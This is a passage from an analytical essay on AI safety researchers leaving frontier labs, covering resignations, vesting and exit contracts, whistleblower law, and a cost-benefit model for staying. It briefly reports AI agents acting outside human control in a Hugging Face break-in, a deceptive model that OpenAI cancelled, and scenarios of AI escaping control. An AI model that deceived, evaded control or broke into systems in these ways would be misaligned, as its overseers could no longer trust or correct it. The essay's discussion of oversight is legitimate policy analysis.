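Lichtenberg thinks the public had become readier to listen. When Hinton left Google, ChatGPT was a few months old and few people worried about data centres. Opinion turned against them in polls in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey opposed building them rapidly. Much of that opposition came from concern about electricity bills, which worried 77 percent, so it is better evidence of distrust of the industry than of fear of extinction. The summer's security incidents probably mattered more, because they gave people a real example of AI systems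 acting outside human control. Senior figures at the labs had also begun to sound worried. Axios reported that two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

Coxon also prepared the announcement well. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Some sceptics took this as a sign of a coordinated campaign. paddo calls it a press embargo, which is ordinary practice for anyone leaving with a message to publicise. The preparation may have given the thread a fast start, but a good launch rarely brings an audience this large.

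The largest difference, in paddo's view, was that people still at Anthropic agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks did so publicly the same night, under their own names. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Both paddo and Lichtenberg count him as a third Anthropic researcher, but he had left the company about two weeks earlier.

These replies probably mattered more for credibility than for reach, though nobody has published the hour-by-hour figures that would show how much they increased the audience. Anthropic could have treated the thread as the opinion of a recent recruit who did not work on safety, but it could not easily treat a reply from the head of its alignment science team that way. The episode therefore depended partly on people who had stayed. If Anthropic's most worried researchers had all resigned years earlier, nobody with Hubinger's standing would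 have been there to confirm what Coxon said. Hubinger and Marks also needed Coxon, whose resignation gave them an occasion to speak and an audience they would not otherwise have had.

The next person to resign cannot count on the same response. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a false warning as well as a true one, so the number of views is no evidence that Coxon was right. A trivial accident of timing can also start a cascade, so a similar post a year later might reach as few people as Sharma's did.

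### What changed after the warning

Anthropic at first replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. But on 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo. The essay included Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators.

Coxon probably doesn't deserve credit for all this, even though the essay appeared four days after his resignation. Amodei says that the acceleration of AI progress since the summer and the Hugging Face break-in had changed his mind. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet. OpenAI had also been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on coordination for several weeks by then. A company is unlikely to settle a policy on outside access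 in four days, so the plan was probably well under way before Coxon resigned. He may have brought the announcement forward, or made it more awkward for rival executives to disagree.

Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concludes that agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is too harsh if it includes the evaluators' access, which is a real change, but paddo is right that Coxon did not get what he had asked for.

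Politicians responded within two days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development. The British government agreed that no country could tackle these risks alone, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*.

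Much of the legislative work began before Coxon resigned. Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI development, and a push in Congress to ban superintelligent AI was under way (Euronews, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) later reported in *AI Safety Newsletter* that the United States and China had begun a new dialogue on AI and that six AI companies had signed a White House accord. Both came within five weeks of Coxon's posts, but governments normally take longer than that to prepare such agreements, and no public evidence shows that he caused either. His clearest effect was on what powerful people were willing to say in public. If that leads to a law, he will deserve part of the credit, though the incidents that had alarmed everyone else will also have contributed.

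### Leaving to inspect the labs

Joe Benton's departure drew much less attention than Coxon's, although Benton had worked on Anthropic's safety team and reported to Hubinger. He left at the end of August to join METR. He had planned to explain his decision later, but Coxon's thread prompted him to write about it that week. Josh Engels has also left a lab for METR.

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) starts from the same fear of uncontrolled AI progress as Coxon. He argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He says many safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because they may take part in enormous harm if their company continues, but less conscientious people will take its place if it stops.

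His solution is capability restraint, and he would consider even holding progress at its present speed a success. He is optimistic that researchers can build the technical tools for this, but he sees a lack of political will and the risk of antitrust liability for companies that agree to restrain themselves as obstacles. He doubts that the political will can develop while only the companies can see what their most advanced systems do. A lab could lose control of its models, or AI could start improving itself extremely fast, without the public ever learning of it. He therefore wants to show that independent checks are possible, so that governments and the public can demand them. He also wants companies to report incidents and near misses, disclose how fast their capabilities are growing, and meet minimum standards in their safety frameworks.

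METR's history supports this argument. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, left in 2021 and founded a small research nonprofit. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, built an evaluations team there that later became METR and helped safety frameworks spread through the industry. Few people have influenced so many companies while working at one of them. However, almost nobody was doing this work when Christiano and Barnes started, an advantage that would be harder to repeat now.

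Replaceability probably also favours Benton's move. Anthropic is rich and has dozens of safety researchers, while METR has few staff and much less money, so an experienced person who moves from Anthropic to METR is likely to fill a bigger gap than they leave. A former insider also knows which records to ask for and which reassuring answers to check. But METR will have more staff whose friends and former managers work at the companies it reviews, and critics already cite such ties as one reason to doubt its independence.

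Benton has given up the power to install safeguards himself. His plan still depends on the labs' cooperation, since Anthropic decides what METR may see and can redact what METR publishes. Unless a law requires disclosure, METR can reveal more about frontier AI only with the companies' consent.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the right to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement for departing staff. In May, journalists exposed these agreements, and OpenAI stopped using employees' shares to make them sign and released former staff from most existing agreements. This is one of the clearest achievements of any departure, because only someone who was leaving could refuse to sign, and the change freed hundreds of other people to speak.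 Reporters and other former employees also helped bring it about.

He then helped organise the June 2024 letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked companies to accept four principles:

- They would not forbid or punish criticism about risks.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body.
- Current and former employees could discuss risks openly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
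- Companies would not retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

Seven of the letter's thirteen signatories gave their names, and six of those seven had already left their labs. The seventh, Neel Nanda, was working at Google DeepMind. Leaving had made it possible for most of the six to sign openly. No frontier lab adopted all four of the letter's principles. California's 2025 law later imposed part of the second and fourth on the largest developers, but many people had worked on that law, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

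Former employees' other campaigns had mixed results. In August 2024, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, formerly of the Superalignment team, publicly criticised OpenAI for opposing an earlier and stricter California safety bill. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. That September, Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that he thought OpenAI's preparations were weak, but Congress passed no law in response.

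In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including both men, asked a court to let them file a brief opposing the company's plan to end its nonprofit parent's control. The next month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The company had been negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had far more power over it than its former staff did. But the former employees could tell the court what OpenAI had promised recruits about its mission, which few outsiders could do with the same authority.

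Kokotajlo's widest influence has come from forecasting. He founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published *AI 2027* in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario of how AI might take over AI research and then escape human control. Vice President JD Vance said a few weeks later that he had read it. Coxon told Time that the project had inspired him and that he hoped to do similar work (The Bhutanese). One person's exit can therefore make the next more likely, by setting an example and by creating somewhere for people to go.

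OpenAI would probably have let Kokotajlo publish very little of this while he worked there. But he lost his inside access when he left. The longer a forecaster is away from a lab, the less he knows about its newest systems, unless people inside keep talking to him.

### Bengio's appeal and the people who stayed

A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio addressed an open appeal to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He begins by saying that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find the solutions in time. He changed his mind when ChatGPT appeared, and now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened earlier.

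Bengio says he does not judge people who stay, and he grants that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that the companies' safety efforts together are "not sufficiently slowing a dangerous race" and sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He does not expect governments to regulate in time. He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio wants people at the companies to see that they have a choice, and to leave if they put safety first.

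His claim about the race is well supported. The labs kept releasing stronger models throughout 2026, and the training pauses lasted weeks. But someone deciding whether to resign needs to know whether leaving would slow the race more than staying, and the appeal gives little evidence on that. Safety work also has purposes other than slowing the race. A researcher who helps stop the release of a deceptive model, as OpenAI's staff did in September, has reduced a danger even if the company trains another the next month.

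The people who stayed have answered this kind of appeal in several ways, though mostly without addressing Bengio directly. Amodei's second essay, published in November, is the closest in time to Bengio's appeal. Amodei recalls facing the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all" and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back. If he is right, careful people at the labs reduce the risk by working there. However, his argument applies only to employees who influence those decisions, and he would be expected to make it because he is the chief executive of a lab.

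Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed to lead the research that might produce one. Bengio could reply that having no plan is a reason to stop. Holden Karnofsky had predicted in 2025 that progress would slow only slightly if everyone worried about the danger stayed away, and that the labs would be more dangerous without them. His prediction is the most direct challenge to Bengio, whose case for leaving depends on many people going before the race slows noticeably. If only a few go, the labs lose some of their most careful staff and hardly slow down. If hundreds of researchers left together, including those who build the models, the result could be very different, but no one has organised such an exit.

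Researchers who leave could join LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. It aims to build AI that is safe by design, meaning that it will not scheme against people and will respect their safety instructions. In October 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero, and Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more. The $200 million is a large sum for safety research, but the computing deals that Anthropic's critics cite total $500 billion, about 2,500 times as much. LawZero can test a new design on small models without matching that sum, but it will need far more money than it has to show that the design still works in systems as capable as the labs' own. A company would then have to choose to use the design.

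### Rotblat and the atomic bomb

Bengio also recalled that in 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, and that the plan failed because neither side would leave the race first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had already left the Manhattan Project by then. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb, and he resigned at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had abandoned their effort. Historians usually call him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. His colleagues tested a bomb about seven months after he left. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and in 1995 he and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

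Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb, but he achieved a great deal later by working for decades against nuclear weapons. The comparison with AI has limits. He left when the rival he feared had dropped out, while the labs' rivals are still competing. Wartime secrecy also kept him from explaining to his colleagues why he was leaving, whereas Coxon reached millions of people in a night. Researchers who expect superintelligence within a few years cannot assume they will have the half century that Rotblat had to be useful.

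### Starting a safer company

Some people leave one lab to found another. This gives them more control than any other route, because founders can choose the company's legal form, first staff and safety rules. But the new lab can also add to competition. It brings in investment that might not otherwise have gone into AI, hires scarce researchers, and gives existing labs another reason to hurry. In most versions of the race model, an extra team raises the risk even if its founders have good intentions.

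Anthropic's founders have had far more influence than Kokotajlo or Benton. When they left OpenAI, they had a few colleagues and no product. Less than six years later, Karpf describes the company as preparing to sell shares after two consecutive profitable quarters, telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion, and "beating OpenAI at its own game". The founders' influence has been both good and bad, since they published the first safety framework but also built one of the systems that Coxon resigned over.

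Ilya Sutskever tried to avoid part of this problem when he founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company said it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, which was supposed to protect it from the pressure of regular launches. It still has an incentive to reach superintelligence before anyone else, and the investors who valued it at about $32 billion by April 2025 presumably expected a return.

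LawZero is a nonprofit with no shareholders to satisfy, which Bengio presents as one of its main strengths. OpenAI also began as a nonprofit, in 2015, but created a for-profit arm four years later because it could not raise enough in donations for the computing power it wanted. LawZero hopes to raise billions from governments instead, which may protect it from investors. It would still face pressure from those governments, some of which want powerful AI of their own.

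## What leaving costs, and what staying costs

Labs pay staff partly in shares that become theirs only if they stay, so how much money researchers give up by leaving depends heavily on when they go. Most who resigned over safety before 2026 had spent years at their labs and, as Axios points out, had presumably collected their shares first, but Jacob Coxon had not.

### How vesting works

Vesting is the schedule by which promised shares become an employee's own. New employees usually wait a year, known as the cliff, and then receive the first 25 percent of their grant at once, as Walker explains in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (2025). The rest normally vests monthly or quarterly over three more years.

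Suppose a researcher joins a private lab and receives 60,000 shares at $20 each, worth $1.2 million. Within a year, investors value the shares at $60. A researcher who leaves after eleven months gets no shares, while one who stays another month gets 15,000, worth $900,000 before tax. After that, 1,250 shares vest each month, worth $75,000 at the same price, so missing any later month costs far less.

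The higher share price still makes it hard to leave after the vesting cliff, because each further year brings the researcher another $900,000 in shares. A rival lab offering the same $1.2 million at current prices would pay only $300,000 a year in shares, and a non-profit has no shares to offer.

According to Coxon, employees' shares at Anthropic began vesting after six months. He left after four, before any of his had vested and ten weeks before the company went public. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised both companies, and the slowdown he wants would probably hurt OpenAI's value too.

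New OpenAI employees who resign early can now keep some shares. The company shortened its vesting cliff, the time employees must work before they receive any shares, from twelve months to six in April 2025. That December, it told staff that it would abolish the cliff, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any shares, as Nusca reports in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025).

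### The share sales

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion, or about $44 million per employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) gets a similar figure by multiplying the 2.8 billion shares promised through outstanding options and stock units by the sale price.

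That average is a poor guide to what a particular researcher would give up. Option holders have to pay an average of $2.91 per share (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*), which takes about $5 billion off the total. More importantly, the total presumably includes unvested shares, and early hires own a large part of it. Cameron cites an estimate that 600 early employees hold at least $100 million each, while Fore cites an estimate of at least 400 such employees. Cameron's source also estimates that up to 2,800 people hold more than $10 million each.

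Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day, Fore reports, and another 35 percent becomes eligible for sale after the company publishes its 2026 results. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes further releases over the following year. These limits, known as a lock-up, delay sales. Employees must stay at the company for their stock to vest, but the lock-up normally applies whether or not they still work there.

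The listing therefore made leaving easier for some employees and harder for others. Long-serving staff can sell vested shares and live on the proceeds while doing unpaid or badly paid work. Recent recruits can now check each day the value of the unvested shares they would forfeit by leaving. On the day trading began, Palazzolo raised the possibility of mass departures in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, but it is too early to know whether they will happen.

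OpenAI has not yet gone public. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). In August its finance chief told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*), and in November its president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Until then, current and former staff can sell their shares mainly through private sales the company arranges, such as one worth $6.6 billion in October 2025.

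### Pay elsewhere

Salaries also fall when a researcher moves to a non-profit or a government institute, though by much less than the share figures suggest. The Anthropic figure below is an outsider's estimate of typical offers, while the others come from job advertisements, a tax filing and an official pay scale.

| Employer and job | Yearly pay | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, mid-level engineer or researcher, 2025 | About $550,000 | Probably included |
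| OpenAI, head of Preparedness, December 2025 | $555,000 | In addition |
| Open Philanthropy, fifth-highest-paid employee of one of its two legal entities, 2023 | About $184,000 | None |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff, 2025 | £65,000 to £145,000 | None |
| US government, general pay scale, 2025 | At most $195,200 | None |

A holding of $10 million equals more than fifty years' pay at the top of the American government scale. Most people would still consider any of these salaries comfortable. Leaving is a large financial sacrifice because lab pay is so high, and it is hardest for researchers who have already taken on a mortgage or made promises to relatives based on that pay. Before he joined Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith planned to keep his spending and commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave.

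### Exit contracts

Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign an exit agreement, or if they signed it and later broke it. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms that month, and Willison (2024) quotes the main passage. The agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. It also forbade them to admit that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether former employees were quiet because they were satisfied or because they had signed.

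Sam Altman replied that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that he had not known about the provision (reprinted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Piper then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. In two cases Piper reviewed, people had seven days to sign.

Altman also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, as Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. That is a weak defence, because the threat of losing shares can work without being carried out. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later changed its policy, which let him keep them.

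On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not cancel vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the promise not to criticise it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release those whose agreements made the promise mutual. A commenter in *OpenAI fallout* worried that some prominent safety researchers might never have received the message; anyone OpenAI had not released would have been unable to say so.

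Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too, apparently in severance agreements and without threatening vested shares. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company was removing them from its standard agreement and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He also said that anyone who had signed one could reveal it, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. In its October 2024 safety framework, Anthropic promised that no such clause would prevent someone from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause.

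### Non-competes, secrets and visas

California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher in San Francisco can move to a rival lab without a waiting period. British courts do enforce them if the terms are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some staff in Britain away from rivals for up to a year, on full pay. Those researchers lose no salary, but for someone who expects superintelligence within three or four years, a year is a large share of the time left before it arrives. The wording of the contract determines whether they can work for an outside evaluator during that year.

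Researchers still have a duty of confidentiality after they leave. They can say that a lab is reckless, but they usually cannot publish the test results that convinced them. American law has a narrow exception for people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

For researchers on a visa, timing can matter more than money. Workers in the United States on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled staff, generally have up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. A large new employer can file the papers in time, but someone who wants to spend half a year writing independently or start a small non-profit may first need a different visa. Leaving can therefore be much riskier for them than for a colleague who has the same opinion of the lab but doesn't depend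 on a visa.

### What whistleblower law protects

Several laws protect staff who report dangers, but each covers only certain people, subjects and recipients.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to act |
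| EU whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities or, under strict conditions, the public |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US federal) | Employees of publicly traded companies | Suspected fraud against shareholders and breaches of securities rules | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor |
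| Dodd-Frank Act (US federal) | People who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission | Breaches of securities law | The commission |

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its special whistleblower protection covers a safety evaluator but probably not an engineer who trains models and notices the same danger. The engineer would have to rely on California's general law, which protects employees who report illegal conduct.

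The federal laws concern financial wrongdoing, though Anthropic's listing has made them more relevant. If the company misled investors about how well its safeguards worked, an employee who reported this would now have Sarbanes-Oxley protection as well. But a lab can take a terrible risk without deceiving shareholders or breaking any law. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would extend federal protection to reports of some dangers that existing laws do not cover.

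These laws give little help to people who take evidence to a journalist or an independent safety group. OpenAI accused the three researchers it fired in October 2026 of taking evidence to such a group, and California's law does not include outside safety groups among its listed recipients. The EU directive goes further and protects public disclosure if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters cannot rely on it, because Britain has left the EU and has its own whistleblower law from 1998.

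### Shares and judgement

Employees who stay avoid these costs, but their shares give them a reason to want the company to grow. Anthropic's share price fell 9 percent on its second day of trading, from $97.17 to $88.30. Someone with $10 million in shares lost about $900,000 on paper that day. A safety evaluator with a holding that size could lose a similar sum by persuading the company to cancel an important launch.

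Carlsmith accepted shares anyway. A critic replied that one of the most basic precautions for someone in such a job is to make sure they won't lose a fortune if they find a model unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the shares created a conflict of interest, because money can bias judgement and what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world. But he did not want to turn the money down casually. He hoped to donate some of it, and he also valued security, the freedom to pay for his own projects, and being able to help his family and perhaps raise children. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He decided to take the shares for now, talk to colleagues and friends about the decision, and give up the shares later if his role or his opinion changed.

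Another Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that shares had almost no effect on their decisions. The employee often argued for things that would cost the company money and could not remember thinking about the share price while doing so. A reader objected that people do not notice everything that influences them.

In an experiment published in 1995 by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, having a side evidently changed how students read evidence, even though they were offered a bonus for accurate predictions. Pairs of students read the same file about a road accident, one on the side of the injured motorcyclist and the other on the side of the driver. Each predicted what a judge would award, and the pair then tried to agree on a settlement. The motorcyclist's side expected much larger awards. When the students knew their side before reading the file, 28 percent of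 pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterwards.

This counts partly in Carlsmith's favour, because he formed and published his main views on AI before he owned any Anthropic shares. But it doesn't protect him from bias when he reads new evidence. An ambiguous safety test result leaves far more room for bias than a file about a road accident.

Giving the money away only partly removes the conflict of interest, because a donor with plans for the money still wants the share price to rise. Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to donate 80 percent of their shares, but by Fore's figures each would still have about $4 billion. Selling shares reduces the conflict more reliably, and is easier for staff of a listed company. But they cannot legally trade on important nonpublic information, and safety staff are often the first to learn of an incident.

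Labs could instead replace safety staff's shares with cash, keeping their total pay the same. Carlsmith considered this, as well as a cheaper version in which safety staff would go without shares. He thought the cheaper version would give good researchers who care about both safety and money a reason to choose capabilities work. He was also unsure whether it was fair to expect this sacrifice only from safety staff, since executives have more shares and more influence.

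A large equity stake can occasionally make a warning more persuasive. One participant thought that an employee who asks for a delay might convince colleagues by pointing out that it will lower the value of everyone's shares, including the employee's own. The same person doubted that this would work on the public, because outsiders cannot easily tell what is good for a company's share price. Many outsiders already believe that warnings of extinction are good for business.

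### What staff may say

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith spent a good deal of time settling what he could publish. The company has to approve public writing specifically about his work there, such as the document describing how Claude should behave. He can write about anything else, including AI, without approval as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also said he would keep the company's communications staff informally updated on what he planned to write about AI.

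These are generous terms, and Carlsmith used them to say in public that his new employer might help cause human extinction. But he was a well-known writer who negotiated before he started, and a junior recruit may not think to ask for the same terms or may not get them. Carlsmith also expected pressures that no contract can remove. He would be busy, he would know things he could not repeat, and readers would treat his opinions as those of an Anthropic employee.

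Readers can also misinterpret an employee's silence. One reader asked why Carlsmith had not signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Several lab employees had signed it. Carlsmith replied that he supported the right kind of global prohibition but had not worked out what sort of public support it should require. Without that reply, an outsider might have thought that he opposed the idea or that Anthropic had stopped him from signing.

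Resigning makes it easier to share opinions but helps much less with sharing evidence, because the duty of confidentiality remains. A researcher whose main complaint is about the company's strategy therefore gains more by leaving than one whose complaint depends on confidential test results. The second researcher may achieve more by staying and reporting through a protected channel.

### How colleagues change minds

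Several people who advised 80,000 Hours on its guide warned that lab staff may come to take the risks less seriously because their colleagues do. The charity thinks staff are unlikely to reverse their views completely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks themselves. In the discussion of Carlsmith's shares, the employee who dismissed the shares' influence admitted to many other sources of bias, including a stable and prestigious job, the pleasure of being in the know and a wish not to hurt people's feelings. Another reader recalled the argument that shares probably distort judgement less than being surrounded by friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing, and thought staff should guard against both.

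The psychologist Theodore Newcomb found a strong effect of this kind at Bennington, an American women's college where the teachers were liberal and most students came from conservative families. In 1936, 62 percent of first-year students preferred the Republican candidate for president, but only 15 percent of those in their last two years did. When Newcomb traced former students about 25 years later, most had kept their liberal views. The study doesn't show how many had learned something and how many had adopted the views of people they admired, and lab employees who change their minds have the same difficulty knowing which they have done.

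Carlsmith therefore planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic, but refused to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues'. This seems right, because access to better evidence is one of the main reasons to work at a lab, and a researcher who rules out being persuaded cannot learn from it. Independent groups also have shared assumptions, and someone who leaves for an organisation full of pessimists may exchange one set of social pressures for another.

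### The company's good name

A respected safety team may lead customers, recruits and politicians to trust a company more than they should. Safety is part of how Anthropic presents itself. Its chief executive promised to put safety first as the shares began trading, according to a Newsweek headline linked in Cameron's report. There is no good measurement of how much safety researchers add to this trust, or how much one more would add.

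Carlsmith accepted that his move to Anthropic would signal some approval of the company, and said this signal was partly accurate, because he would feel less comfortable working for some of its competitors. He published his reasons so that people could see how limited his approval was. He said he was more worried about misaligned AI than his typical colleague seemed to be, and might have pushed harder for regulation. He did not intend to defend everything Anthropic did, but he felt no duty to object publicly every time he disagreed.

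A famous employee can correct a false impression in this way, but most safety researchers have no audience. Outsiders can see how large a team is, but not that half of it may be alarmed. But an unknown researcher adds very little to the company's reputation. The concern is most serious for prominent people who stay silent, because the company benefits from their reputation and the public never hears their doubts.

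### Safety research that helps products

Useful safety research often makes a model easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also helped sales, but by making it easier for the company to release a model it might otherwise have had to hold back.

Such a safeguard can fail to reduce the total danger, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company releases one model a year, and each model has a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident. A new safeguard cuts that chance to 1 percent. If the company now feels safe enough to release three models a year, the yearly chance of an accident rises to about 3 percent, higher than it was without the safeguard.

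80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, even when it also speeds up the field, but notes that experts disagree about which research does. It also thinks building larger models has done more to bring powerful AI closer than refining them after training, so refinement may do less harm than it seems. But refinement also makes better products, which attract investment that pays for larger models. Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety used to worry too much about helping capabilities by accident.

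Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, defended that work in a 2023 essay. He argued that other people would have made models similarly useful before long, and that researchers needed the method as a basis for harder problems, such as supervising AI that is smarter than its supervisors. If others would soon have developed the method, they would also have produced its safety benefits, so the first argument also weakens the case for the work. The second argument is stronger, but it depends on the harder research being done in time.

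Research most clearly helps safety when its results can stop a launch as well as permit one. A test for deception meets this standard, and OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a bad result can matter. A method that only makes a model less annoying does not meet the standard, even if a safety team invented it.

### Explanations and justifications

A researcher may stay because of unvested shares, a visa, a mortgage, admired colleagues or fear of a dull job elsewhere, but none of these reasons shows that the person's work makes AI less dangerous. To justify staying on safety grounds, the researcher has to point to what the work achieves, such as a safeguard that nobody else would have installed.

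A researcher may be doing valuable work and also be unwilling to lose $900,000. Critics who point out the money give a reason to check the researcher's argument for staying more carefully, but they do not refute it. Personal reasons can also carry some moral weight. Someone who supports sick parents can admit that the salary matters, though the more harm the job does, the less such a reason can excuse.

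Donations are the hardest case, because the same shares that tempt someone to stay may pay for a lot of safety work elsewhere. An Anthropic employee explained that early staff could give away up to half of their shares and have the company add three times as much, while later staff could give up to a quarter and have it matched once. On the later terms, someone with $4 million in shares could turn a $1 million gift into $2 million, enough to pay ten researchers $200,000 each for a year. This may justify keeping a lucrative job, but the same argument applies to someone in marketing, and it isn't evidence that the safety work itself is worth doing. One reader also urged employees to donate soon, because the money would be useless after a catastrophe.

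Anthropic's listing will provide some evidence of how much safety staff have stayed for the money. If they start leaving soon after their shares vest and they are free to sell, money probably kept many of them there longer than their convictions would have. This evidence will be imperfect because newly rich people also leave jobs when they are tired or want to start something of their own.

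## Weighing the choice: two worked cases and conditions for leaving

To compare a job inside a lab with one outside, a researcher needs a common unit for weighing access to models, influence over executives, competition between labs and what they would lose by resigning. The obvious unit is the change in the chance of an AI catastrophe. One person changes that chance very little, so the figures below are in chances per million. A reduction of 100 per million is one hundredth of a percentage point.

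### The comparison

The calculation covers one year of work, since the researcher can repeat the calculation the next year. It compares each option with the researcher doing no AI work that year and the lab filling the post if it can.

Staying is worth *R* × *a* × *u* − *C* − *K*. Leaving is worth *W* + *V*.

- *R* is the risk that the year's work would remove if the lab put it to use.
- *a* is the chance that the lab does so.
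- *u* is the share of the benefit that a replacement would not have produced. If the post would have stayed empty, *u* is 100 percent.
- *C* is the harm from bringing more powerful AI sooner.
- *K* is the harm from lending the lab credibility it does not deserve.
- *W* is the risk that the researcher's work outside the lab would remove.
- *V* is the effect of speaking out on leaving, which is zero for someone who goes quietly.

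*C* and *K* include only the harm beyond what a replacement would have caused, and *W* includes only what nobody else would have done. Because the first three terms are multiplied, a safeguard, however good, has no value if nobody installs it or if the next person in the job would have built it just as well.

### Ruth and Owen

Ruth is one of ten safety staff at a careless company like the one in Buck Shlegeris's essay, and Owen is one of 300 at a careful company. Both build systems that monitor what their company's AI agents do. Every number in the table is an assumption, because nobody has measured these quantities for a real researcher.

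| | Symbol | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed if the lab uses the work | *R* | 200 | 150 |
| Chance that it does | *a* | 30% | 80% |
| Share a replacement would not have done | *u* | 80% | 15% |
| Extra harm from faster capabilities | *C* | 5 | 3 |
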